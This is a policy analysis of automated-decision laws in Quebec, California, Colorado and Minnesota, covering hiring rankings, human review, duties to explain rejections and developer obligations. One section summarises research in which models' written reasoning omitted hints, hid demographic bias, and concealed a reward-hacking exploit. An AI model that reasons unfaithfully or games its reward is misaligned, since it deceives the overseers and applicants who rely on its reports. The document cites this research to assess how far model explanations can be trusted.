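The attorney general may clarify what "materially influence" means. On 11 August 2026 the attorney general's department published draft rules and, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), asked the public to choose between two standards:

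- **Trifling impact.** An output is de minimis only if its effect on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental. It can still count even if other factors mattered more.
- **Substantial factor.** An output is de minimis unless it was a substantial factor. It may not count if independent information played a significantly larger role.

Under either standard, the department would presume that a rank, score, recommendation or similar output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen what they would see, and the outcome was consistent with it.

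The standards differ in how a company could rebut this presumption. Under the trifling-impact standard, it could show that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output, never looked at the output, or decided against it. It could also show that the decision followed from a documented rule the company applies consistently, such as a minimum grade average. Under the substantial-factor standard, it could show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis. This is close to California's test for human involvement, so Colorado's threshold could end up near California's even though Colorado's statute is broader.

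The trifling-impact standard fits the statute better. The legislature wrote "non-de minimis" and could have written "substantial" if it had wanted a higher bar. The argument for the substantial-factor standard is practical, since companies that already meet California's conditions could use the same process in both states.

The department issued an interim draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, to the draft's presumption of material influence and its definition of a de minimis factor, and asked the department to narrow both to the statutory standard. The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect, but the department had offered only to focus enforcement on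 "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and two other consumer groups urged stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing on 26 October.

The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and human review by 1 January 2027, but makes rules on material influence optional. Without the optional rules, companies and courts would have only the statutory definition to work with.

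### What a covered decision requires

**Notice.** In Quebec, a company must tell the person about the automated processing no later than when it tells them the decision, so a rejection letter can do both. Only advance notice gives people a chance to withdraw before the software assesses them, and both California and Colorado require it. In California, the notice must come before the business uses the technology, and Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* counts it among the significant new obligations for employers. Colorado's 2026 law accepts a prominent public notice near the point of interaction, such as a link on a careers page.

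**Opt-out.** In California, people can generally opt out of a business's use of ADMT for a significant decision about them. If the processing has already begun, the business must stop using that technology on their information within 15 business days. CalPrivacy's regulations allow a business to refuse in these cases:

- It lets the person appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.
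- It uses the technology solely to assess ability to perform at work or in an educational programme, for a hiring or admission decision. The technology must work for that purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate.
- It uses the technology solely to assign work or set pay, subject to the same two requirements.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* require a company to honour an opt-out from profiling that is solely automated or human reviewed. The company may refuse if the profiling is human involved, but must then explain, among other things, the human's role. Whatever that role, the company must still carry out a data protection assessment before risky profiling. Quebec's section 12.1 and Colorado's 2026 law give no right to opt out, so people can use them to challenge an automated decision but not to insist that a human make it in the first place.

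In Quebec, a person can have the information behind an automated decision corrected, and the company must keep that information for at least a year. Colorado's 2026 law gives a similar right after an adverse outcome, but it does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. A job applicant could correct a wrong graduation date but not a low ranking. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would let the applicant ask the employer to repeat the decision with the corrected data. With a general-purpose model, repeating the decision may not show what the correction changed, because the same prompt can produce a different ranking each time.

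**Human review.** Quebec requires companies to let the person affected put their case to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision. Its law sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. Colorado's 2026 law requires the reviewer to be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. But companies have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

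The August draft would make that exception harder to use. The company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable, given factors such as the harm, the cost and the company's size. If the decision was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", such as housing, the department would presume that a review was reasonable. The reviewer should normally be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The review would have to be finished within 45 days. The draft would also bar using ADMT in the review, so an employer could not use a second model to check the first.

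These details come from the August draft, and the final rules may differ. California has no general right to human review, but a business that offers an appeal to a human can refuse opt-outs. This gives companies a reason to offer review after a decision, and the human-involvement test gives them a reason to include a person in making it.

### Ranking 200 job applicants

Suppose an employer gives a general-purpose model 200 job applications, asks it to rank them, and interviews the top ten. The result under each test depends on what the recruiter does.

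| Test | (a) No human review | (b) Recruiter approves the list without reading further | (c) Recruiter reads every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, section 12.1 | Applies | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| California, ADMT | Applies | Applies | Does not apply if the recruiter can also interpret the ranking and depart from it |
| Colorado Privacy Act rules | Act excludes job applicants; otherwise solely automated | Act excludes job applicants; otherwise human reviewed | Act excludes job applicants; otherwise human involved |
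| Colorado's 2026 ADMT law | Applies | Applies | Probably applies under the trifling-impact standard, but probably not under the substantial-factor standard |

If the 200 people were applying for a flat instead of a job, the Colorado Privacy Act would apply. They could opt out of the ranking in cases (a) and (b), but the landlord could refuse an opt-out request in case (c).

Case (a) is straightforward under the three laws that cover applicants. Colorado's August draft includes a similar example, in which an employer uses covered technology to choose 10 of 87 candidates for interview.

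In case (b), the recruiter fails California's test because they don't weigh the ranking with anything else, even if they have full authority to change it. Quebec's text is less clear. The better reading is that a decision approved without any assessment is still exclusively automated, since otherwise a company could avoid section 12.1 by having someone click a button. But the employer could argue that a person's approval is enough.

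European law supports this reading, though it does not bind Quebec's courts. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made an automated decision when it scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, if the lender drew strongly on that score. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Scoring and the CJEU Decision on SCHUFA* notes that the ruling is of interest in Quebec because section 12.1 imposes a similar obligation. If Quebec's courts followed the ruling, the section could apply to a recruitment agency that ranks candidates for an employer, as well as to the employer that rejects them.

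In case (c), Quebec's section does not apply because a person has assessed each applicant. California's test is less straightforward because it requires the recruiter to know how to interpret the ranking. A dedicated hiring tool may come with instructions explaining what its scores measure. But a general-purpose model's ranking may reflect little more than the wording of the prompt, and the recruiter may have no sound basis for explaining why the 10th candidate ranked above the 11th.

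In Colorado, the outcome in case (c) may depend on when the recruiter sees the ranking. If the recruiter records a judgment on each file first, the employer can rebut the presumption under either standard. If the recruiter sees the ranking first, it may have influenced everything that followed, and the employer would have trouble proving otherwise under the trifling-impact standard. The result can also vary between applicants. The presumption applies to someone whom the model ranked 180th and the recruiter rejected, but not to someone whom the model ranked third and the recruiter rejected. The employer cannot know beforehand which applicants the presumption will cover, so it would be prudent to notify all 200.

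Many employers would probably choose a cheaper process than any of these, in which the recruiter reads only the 30 highest-ranked files. The recruiter is involved in choosing among those 30, but the model alone eliminates the other 170 applicants. For those applicants, the result is the same as in case (a), and Colorado's presumption expressly covers outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees. To stay outside California's rules, the employer would have to give up much of the time the model saves.

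Even where California's rules apply, the exception for hiring may prevent the applicants from opting out. To rely on it, the employer needs a ranking that works as an assessment of ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that pasted applications into a chatbot without testing it would struggle to show this. The British Columbia and Alberta statutes have no separate rules on automated decisions, so these distinctions don't matter there, and an employer owes the general duties of reasonable purpose and accuracy in all three cases.

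Wherever the table shows that a law applies, the employer must notify applicants and answer their requests. A frontier developer has those duties when it uses its own model to choose its staff.

### Summaries that a person relies on

Suppose the model does not rank the applicants but summarises each application in five lines, and a manager decides from the summaries alone.

Colorado's 2026 law excludes tools that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A separate exclusion for summaries applies only if the system produces no score, recommendation, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The draft standards define "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. Under that definition, "solid experience but limited leadership potential" would be an inference,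 but "six years in retail, two as a supervisor" would not. Language models readily write such characterisations unless the prompt prevents it.

The distinction does not account for a summary that contains only facts but leaves out the applicant's best qualification. That omission can lead to a rejection, and a manager who never opens the file will not notice it. Under the trifling-impact standard, the department would consider whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output. That factor would help only if the tool counted as ADMT, and the exclusion for summary tools may mean it does not.

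In California, the employer would argue that the manager made the decision and the model only supplied information. An applicant could answer that human involvement requires the manager to weigh the output with other information, and the manager had no other information. The employer's argument fits the definition better, because a neutral summary contains no decision for the manager to adopt. The argument weakens as the summary becomes more evaluative, and it fails if the manager simply follows a recommendation at the end of the summary.

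Quebec's section 12.1 would not apply, since the manager exercises judgment, but the province's duty of accuracy would, because the employer is using the information to make a decision about someone. An employer that rejects a candidate because the model invented a gap in their employment history may breach that duty, whether the manager or the model made the decision.

### Agents that act for a consumer

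The laws are written for cases where an organisation makes a decision about a person. An AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks such as filling in forms on websites, may instead act on that person's instructions. For example, a woman might ask an agent to find flats and apply for them, and it might skip a building because it infers from her bank balance that she could not afford the rent.

The agent has probably not made a significant decision under California's rules, because nobody has provided or denied her housing. In Quebec, she could argue that the company running the agent used her information to make an automated decision about her. The company would reply that it was carrying out her instructions, which seems a more natural description.

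Colorado's 2026 law is less clear. Its definition of a consequential decision includes an action about a consumer that relates to her access to a home, and it does not say that the landlord must take that action. The law excludes search and product recommendations, so it should not cover an agent that only lists flats, but an agent that chooses where to apply does more than that. On a broad reading, a frontier developer that offers such an agent would itself be a deployer and would have to notify its users and offer them human review. The legislature probably did not intend this, and the August draft does not settle the question.

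The landlord's position is simpler. If its software rejects the application, the usual tests apply whether the woman or her agent filled in the form.

AI agents could also exercise people's rights for them, for example by requesting a human review after every rejection. California lets consumers authorise someone else to make requests, but CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) limits authorised agents to "a natural person or a business entity". Software does not qualify, although the company that runs it might. Colorado's August draft requires companies to check that a request comes from the consumer or a legally authorised guardian, so it is unclear whether an AI agent could make one.

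### Chatbots that give advice

Quebec's and California's tests are hard to apply when someone asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer or appeal a refused loan. The chatbot gives an opinion and the user decides what to do, so the developer has made no decision about the user.

Colorado's 2026 law explicitly excludes technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, answer questions or make recommendations. The exclusion applies only if no one has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in one. A frontier developer can meet much of this through its own marketing and terms of use.

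An employer that ranks applicants with the same chatbot probably cannot rely on those terms to avoid the law. The exclusion does not apply if "a person" intends the technology for a consequential decision, and the employer is such a person. The employer would then have a deployer's duties for a use that the developer had forbidden, and the developer could argue that its own duties under the law do not apply.

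A company's own customer-service chatbot is a harder case. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that people with her income are usually refused, and she does not apply. The bank could argue that it made no decision. In Colorado, she could respond that the bank configured the chatbot to discuss eligibility and that its answer affected her access to a loan. In California, her claim is weaker because the bank never denied her a loan. If the chatbot instead took her details and told her that she did not qualify, the bank would have used it to make a decision under both states' laws.

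Colorado has other rules for chatbots that give advice. Its Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to protect minors and to tell users that they are talking to AI. Under the August draft, operators would have to turn off training on minors' personal data by default. The CAI asked OpenAI to do something similar for all users in Quebec.

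## What has to be explained, and whether a language model can explain it

When one of these laws covers a decision, the person affected can usually find out something about how the company reached it. A lender, for example, could describe its software in general terms, such as by saying that it weighs income against debts. It could give the factors behind one refusal, such as the applicant's $9,000 credit-card balance. It could also tell the applicant what to do differently, such as paying off half of the balance. Quebec, California, Colorado and Minnesota each require a different mix of these explanations.

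### The four duties

Under section 12.1 of Quebec's Private Sector Act, the company must explain an automated decision if the person asks. It must disclose the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". The Act does not define these terms. The most natural reading is that a factor is a consideration, such as length of experience, and a parameter is a setting that controls how the system treats it, such as a minimum score. Engineers also call a model's weights parameters, but a list of billions of numbers would not explain the decision to a rejected applicant. The section sets no deadline for the answer.

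California requires businesses to explain automated decision-making technology (ADMT) before they use it and again on request. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the notice before use must cover the categories of personal information that affect the output, the type of output, the human's role and the process for people who opt out. Afterwards, anyone can ask how the technology processed their information, which CalPrivacy's regulations call the "logic" of the ADMT. They can also ask what it produced, how the business used that output and whether it will use it again. The business normally has 45 days to reply. An employer that can lawfully refuse opt-outs must still answer these requests.

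Colorado's statute requires deployers to send people a plain-language description of an adverse decision, and of the part the technology played in it, within 30 days and without being asked. An adverse outcome can be a refusal, or terms so much worse than other people's that they limit access. The person can then request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The requirement to give reasons comes from the attorney general's draft rules, not the statute, so its final wording matters a great deal.

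Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since 31 July 2025, covers profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A person may question the result and learn the reason for it. If feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do to get one in future. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision re-evaluated. Renters can use these rights, but the law, like the Colorado Privacy Act, largely excludes job applicants.

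| Law | When | General description | Factors behind the decision | What the person could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, section 12.1 | On request | Only as far as the "parameters" reveal it | Personal information, reasons, principal factors | Not required |
| California's ADMT regulations | Before use, and on request | Categories of information, type of output, alternative process | How the system processed the person's information; output; outcome | Not required |
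| Colorado's 2026 ADMT law | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Name, version, developer and data sources, on request | Role of the technology; principal reasons under the draft rules | Missing information only, under the draft rules |
| Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act | On request | Not required | The reason for the result; the personal data used | Required if feasible |

### What Colorado's draft rules count as a reason

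The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require deployers to give the principal reasons "with specificity". A deployer could not simply cite its internal standards. If it relied on an inference, such as an employer's guess at an applicant's socioeconomic status from their job history and address, it would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. It would also have to disclose any score it relied on, any fact that led to automatic rejection, and any missing information that it needed to decide.

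Under another clause, which matters more for language models, a deployer does not comply if it cannot explain how the technology influenced the decision or cannot accurately give the principal reasons, even if the model is hard to explain.

Yet the draft is lenient about what counts as a reason. It accepts a statement that the outcome was based on "the applicant's credit score and length of employment", which doesn't indicate what was wrong with either. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* describes a comment on the October revision in which Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, objected to this kind of answer. Telling an applicant that the employer considered "employment information" gives them nothing to check. If the employer explains that its records show four months of relevant experience against a minimum of twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, the way the employer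 applied the minimum, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also separates the factors that generated an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. An employer that interviews only a model's top ten applicants can truthfully tell the one ranked 47th that the ranking was its reason, but that answer is almost useless to the applicant.

Business groups think the rules already go too far. Crenshaw objected that the October draft treats a person's final rank or score as personal data that a deployer must hand over on request, which could help people reverse-engineer a credit or fraud model. This risk is smaller for an employer using a general-purpose model, because one applicant's rank reveals little about the model. The draft also requires deployers to identify data sources by name, and presumes that they know where their vendors' data came from.

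### What a model's own explanation is worth

A lender that uses a points-based formula can read the reason for a refusal off it. A language model instead passes an application through billions of weights, none of which stands neatly for "supervision experience", and produces text. If the employer asks the model why it placed someone 47th, it generates the answer in the same way. The answer may be a sensible account of why such a candidate might come 47th, but the model writes it after the ranking, and it might not match the computation that produced the ranking.

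Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a simple sum did not match how it had computed the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's computation as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer and another computed the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is how people explain addition in its training text.

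Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, offer better evidence because the working can shape the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested how complete that working is. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or the answer itself in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so complete reasoning would have mentioned it. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so length was not a sign of completeness.

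The same team also trained a model on tasks where it could earn a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. GPT-4o mini systematically gave contradictory answers and justified each one in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 0.04% when it reasoned before answering. The same Claude model did badly on the hints because that experiment counted only cases where an outside influence had already changed the answer. The evaluator METR argued in 2025 that reasoning is much more informative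 when a model cannot use a clue without working through it in writing.

Hiring looks more like the hint experiment, because a model can react to a name or a university without written working. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decide whom to interview, and varied the race and gender that each application suggested. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models also inferred race and gender from subtle cues such as college affiliations. Their written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. An employer that copied this reasoning into a rejection letter would send a false explanation and miss evidence of discrimination.

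Newer models have replaced all of these, and their rates may be quite different. The employer still cannot tell from a single explanation whether it is accurate.

### Four ways to find out why

An employer has other sources of evidence, and none of them depends on the model's account of itself.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logged prompts and inputs | What information the model received and what instructions it followed | How much each fact counted |
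| Fixed scoring criteria | How the scores produced the result | Why the model gave a particular score |
| Repeated runs | Whether the result is stable | What caused it |
| Counterfactual tests | Whether changing one fact changes the result | Facts that nobody thought to change |

Keeping logs takes the least effort of these methods, and all the others depend on it. Nobody can reconstruct a decision without the exact prompt, the application as the model received it, and the model version. Quebec's one-year retention rule covers the personal information used but does not expressly cover the prompt. Colorado requires deployers to keep for three years the records they need to demonstrate compliance, and lists version identifiers among the examples.

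An employer can catch a weak explanation before sending it by running the model several times on the same applications. If an applicant reaches the top ten in 10 of 20 identical runs, the rejection was mainly due to chance, and a letter citing limited leadership experience would be misleading.

A counterfactual test adds a change to the repeated runs. Let p₀ be the share of runs in which the applicant reaches the top ten with the original file, and p₁ the share after the employer changes one fact, such as adding a year of supervision. The estimated effect of the fact is

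p₁ − p₀

and with n runs of each version, its standard error is

√[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n].

Suppose the employer runs each version 50 times and the share rises from 10% to 70%. The effect is 60 percentage points with a standard error of about 8, so the missing year clearly mattered. If the share rises only to 20%, the effect is 10 points with a standard error of about 7, and the employer can't rule out chance.

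The employer has to run this test itself because a model's guess about what would change its decision is unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne and colleagues asked models to make a prediction and then edit the input so that the prediction would change. The models usually made far larger edits than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, they typically made one that was too small. Advice based on such guesses could lead a renter to fix the wrong problem.

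Cost is the other obstacle. If each of 200 applications runs to 1,000 tokens, one ranking takes 200,000 tokens and 50 rankings take 10 million. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, testing one fact costs about $30. Testing five facts for each of the 190 rejected applicants would cost $28,500. Few employers would spend that much, though they could afford to run the tests for the handful of applicants who ask. Employers in Quebec and California have to answer only those who ask, but Colorado's notice goes to everyone the software helped to reject.

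Fixed criteria reduce the cost because the model can score each file separately. Testing the same 950 changes 50 times each then takes 47.5 million tokens, or about $143. An applicant's score also no longer depends on which other files are in the prompt.

### Letters to a rejected applicant

Suppose the employer with 200 applicants is hiring a store manager. The model reads each application separately, extracts the number of months the applicant has supervised staff, and scores the applicant's stock control and customer service skills out of ten against written descriptions. Ordinary code gives one point for every two months of supervision, up to ten, and adds the three scores. Without anyone checking the results, the employer interviews the ten highest scorers, who all have at least 25 points. One applicant, who has supervised staff for eight months, gets 4, 8 and 9 points and is rejected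 with a total of 21.

The letters below leave out contact details and standard wording about rights.

In Quebec, if the applicant asks:

> We used software alone to make this decision. It used your employment history, certificates and cover letter. You scored 21 out of 30, and we interviewed the ten highest scorers, who all had at least 25. You lost the most points on supervision, where you earned 4 out of 10 because your application shows eight months of supervisory experience. You earned 8 for stock control and 9 for customer service. You can correct this information and put your case to our hiring director, who can change the decision.

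In California, again on request:

> We used a language model to select applicants for interview. It found eight months of supervision in your application, worth 4 points. It also compared your application with our written criteria and gave you 8 points for stock control and 9 for customer service. Our software added the scores and ranked the totals. We did not interview you because your total of 21 was outside the top ten. Nobody reviewed the result, we considered nothing else, and we will not use your scores again.

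In Colorado, within 30 days and without a request:

> We decided not to interview you for the store manager job, based solely on an automated system's score of your application. You scored 21 out of 30, and we interviewed people with 25 or more. The principal reason is that your application shows eight months of supervising staff, which earned 4 points out of 10. You can use this link to see the system's name, version and developer and the sources of your data, correct a fact, or ask for a human review.

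Minnesota's law would not normally cover the applicant, so the fourth letter goes to a renter whose application a landlord scored in the same way:

> You scored 14 out of 20, and we offered viewings to people who scored 16 or more. You lost six points because your landlord references cover seven months and full marks require twelve. With twelve months of references, you would have scored 20. For future applications, you could ask an earlier landlord for a reference. We used your references and proof of income, and you can review both.

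The employer could easily have told the store manager applicant something similar, since 18 months of supervision would have raised the total to 26, but only Minnesota's statute requires such an explanation.

A generic letter would fail under all four laws:

> We used AI-assisted tools as part of a holistic review under our internal hiring standards. Other candidates more closely matched our requirements.

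It doesn't disclose any personal information, factor or score, or what role the software played, and it doesn't indicate what the reader could change. The Colorado draft specifically rules out appeals to internal standards.

An employer that pasted all 200 applications into a chatbot and asked for the best ten could not truthfully write any of the first three letters. It could disclose the applicant's data and rank, but it would have to run tests to find the reasons for that rank. Employers whose recruiters independently assess every file might owe no letter in California or Quebec. The same may be true in Colorado because, under the October draft as Crenshaw describes it, an independent review of substantial information can rebut the presumption of material influence.

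### What only the developer can supply

The employer can write nearly all of these letters alone. It knows what it decided, what the applicant submitted, how it combined the scores and whether a person checked them. It can also run repeated and counterfactual tests through an ordinary API account.

An employer needs the same version of the model to repeat a test, and it depends on the developer for that version. If the developer retires the version or changes it without notice, the employer can no longer check why it rejected someone, unless it ran its tests at the time of the decision. Developers also control how much of a model's reasoning customers see, and some supply only a summary. The employer can get the categories of training data and the model's known weaknesses only from the developer, though this information rarely explains why one applicant lost to another.

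Many employers buy hiring products that vendors have built on a frontier developer's model. The vendor writes the prompt and the scoring criteria, so it has the information most needed to explain a result. The frontier developer may know nothing about either. Ogletree Deakins expects that stronger disclosure by developers will help employers choose between tools.

Colorado's August draft goes further by calling for developers to give deployers, as appropriate, instructions for determining the reasoning and primary factors behind an output. A vendor whose software applies fixed criteria can do that. A frontier developer can document the settings and recommend tests, but it cannot supply a reliable method for determining why a general-purpose model produced an output. The statute excuses a deployer from passing on some details, such as the version number, if it never received them, but it has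 no similar exception for describing the part the software played.

### Simpler systems or better-written boilerplate

Duties to explain decisions could make companies use models more cautiously. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers that if a vendor cannot produce the principal reasons behind an individual output, its tool will be unusable for Colorado employment decisions once the rules take effect. Vendors would then have a commercial reason to break a decision into criteria, use the model only to extract facts, and do the arithmetic in ordinary code. The applicant would get a reason they can check, and the vendor could find errors more easily.

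Fixed criteria lose some of the benefits of a general-purpose model, such as its ability to recognise that an army quartermaster has managed stock and people without ever working in a shop. The employer can add a criterion for equivalent experience, but must then explain how the model judged equivalence. Criteria can also be bad, and a clear explanation does not make a pointless requirement fair.

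The contrary prediction is that companies will keep their systems and improve their letters. American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, yet in 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had to warn them not to pick the closest reason from its sample checklist when it wasn't the real one. Language models make it easier to give false reasons. An employer could have one write 190 letters, each citing details from the applicant's own CV, without establishing that any of those details affected the ranking. Readers who would recognise an empty form letter can't tell when a specific, plausible reason is false.

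The August draft seems more likely than the other laws to produce simpler systems, because it requires companies to give everyone accurate reasons and treats an inability to explain as a violation. Where companies explain only on request, they can handle the few requests individually and leave the system unchanged. The draft's effect depends on someone comparing the letters with logs and test results, since a false reason looks the same on paper as a true one.

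Colorado could also give employers a more direct reason to use simpler tools. Crenshaw asked the department to confirm that tools applying fixed criteria set by people, such as if-then cut-offs, are not covered technology. If the department agreed, an employer that replaced a model's judgement with a requirement of at least twelve months' experience would no longer have to send rejected applicants an explanation.

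## How duties are divided between developers and deployers

An employer that uses a general-purpose model to rank job applicants must give them notices and reasons, but it did not choose the training data and cannot change the model. California and Colorado both drafted rules that would have required more of the model's developer, then cut them back before they took effect. The developer's remaining duties depend largely on how it describes its product and what it lets customers do with it.

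### California's draft and final rules

On 8 November 2024 the board of CalPrivacy (then known as CPPA) voted 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking, according to MultiState's *California's Proposed Rules on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Two weeks later the agency published a draft that would have applied directly to frontier developers. A business would have needed to weigh the privacy risks against the benefits in a risk assessment before using personal information to train AI "capable of being used" for any purpose on a list. The list included significant decisions, identifying people, making deepfakes and operating "generative models, such as large language models". Because the test was what the model could do, a developer could not have avoided this requirement by disclaiming particular uses.

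| Subject | November 2024 draft | Final regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Training that needs a risk assessment | AI capable of significant decisions, identification, deepfakes or generative uses | ADMT intended for significant decisions; face or emotion recognition and similar systems |
| Risks outweigh benefits | The business must not go ahead | Restricting or prohibiting the processing is the assessment's "goal" |
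| Opting out of training | Yes, for ADMT capable of certain uses | No |
| Facts for business customers | All facts they need to assess any listed activity, plus an explanation of the system's limits | Available facts they need to assess its use for significant decisions |
| What the agency receives | A shortened version of each assessment | Numbers, categories of information and an attestation under penalty of perjury; full reports on request |

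The draft's training opt-out covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that could be used for a significant decision, though it did not name language models. The draft defined ADMT to include tools whose output was only a key factor in a person's decision. Most general-purpose models would have met that test, so Californians would probably have had a right to keep their chats out of training. The draft would have done less about scraped text, because the CCPA does not protect most public posts.

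### Who asked for the cuts

Businesses and their associations wrote 90% of the early comments on the rules, according to LAist. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions (CalChamber, 2025). In a *Legislative Letter to CPPA* (2025), state legislators argued that the agency had no authority to regulate any AI, "generative or otherwise", because Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure that created the agency, does not mention AI.

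The legislators' case against the agency was stronger on model training than on automated decision-making. The CCPA expressly directs the agency to write rules on people's rights over automated decision-making, but the agency's power over training comes from a more general instruction to require assessments of risky processing. The agency could answer that training on personal information is processing, regardless of the product.

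Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the campaigns for the state's privacy law, warned that the agency would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties" if it passed the draft. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reports that on 4 April 2025 the board narrowed key definitions and dropped limits on using personal data to train AI. Fisher Phillips' *Newsom vs. Privacy Watchdog* (2025) dates Governor Newsom's letter warning of "unintended consequences" to 23 April, so the letter cannot have caused those cuts. It may have influenced the revised draft that the board approved on 1 May, which no longer regulated AI at all. The agency also had only one year to finish the rulemaking or start again (National Law Review, 2025).

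In April EPIC (2025) joined labour and consumer groups in urging the agency to proceed with the rules, and in May EPIC asked it to restore the earlier text. The agency made no substantive changes after the second round of comments, and its board adopted the rules in July. Neither side was satisfied. CalChamber called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin", and *Californians Deserve Better than Newsom's 'DOGE but Better'* (Geoghegan, 2025) compared the outcome to federal deregulation.

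According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), the agency estimated that narrowing the rules cut businesses' ten-year costs from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. National Law Review puts the first-year savings at about $2.25 billion, or 64%. These figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, so they do not show what the rules on model training would have cost.

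In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the agency said it had dropped generative models to simplify implementation for businesses "at this time". It did not cite a lack of authority, so a later board could try again.

### What California still requires of developers

The final regulations (CPPA, 2026), which took effect on 1 January, require a risk assessment when a business "intends to use" personal information to train ADMT for a significant decision. The definition of intent includes permitting others to use the information in this way. If a frontier developer's terms let customers use its model to choose borrowers without human involvement, the developer arguably meets the definition even if it never considered lending.

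The technology must still count as ADMT, which means it replaces human judgement. A developer can therefore stay outside this rule by requiring its customers to have a person weigh each decision. If it knows that customers ignore the requirement and does nothing, the agency could argue that the developer permits the use.

A business also needs a risk assessment before it processes sensitive personal information, such as health information, whatever technology it uses. A developer that trains on chats could again argue that it is not trying to learn about anyone's health. But if the rule applies, the developer must give a specific purpose. The regulations reject "to improve our services" as too generic, and developers usually give a similar reason for training on chats. If the training began before 2026 and continues, the assessment is due by 31 December 2027. The developer must hand over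 the full report only if the agency or the attorney general asks for it, within 30 days of the request.

A developer that makes ADMT available to another business for a significant decision must also supply the facts the business needs for its own risk assessment. This duty covers only facts the developer already has and applies only to ADMT trained on personal information. The regulations do not specify when a model sold for general use counts as available for a significant decision.

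### The repeal of Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Colorado's earlier law would have placed heavier duties on developers than California's final text does. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made or substantially influenced decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Developers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination arising from a system's intended and contracted uses. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, they would also have had to give deployers summaries of the training data and information about known discrimination risks, and maintain a public inventory of use cases. After discovering a discrimination risk, they would have had 90 days to disclose it to deployers and the attorney general.

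The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April while a challenge by the AI company xAI was pending, and the legislature replaced it in May. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) contrasts the old Act's focus on preventing discrimination with the new law's focus on notice. *Colorado Act Legislation* (Taft, 2026) attributes the change to several years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and groups worried about the cost to companies. Many in the technology industry had said the old Act would make companies avoid the state.

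From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly requires developers of covered technology to give deployers:

- a general statement of its intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks;
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and reviewing its output;
- the information deployers need for their own notices to consumers.

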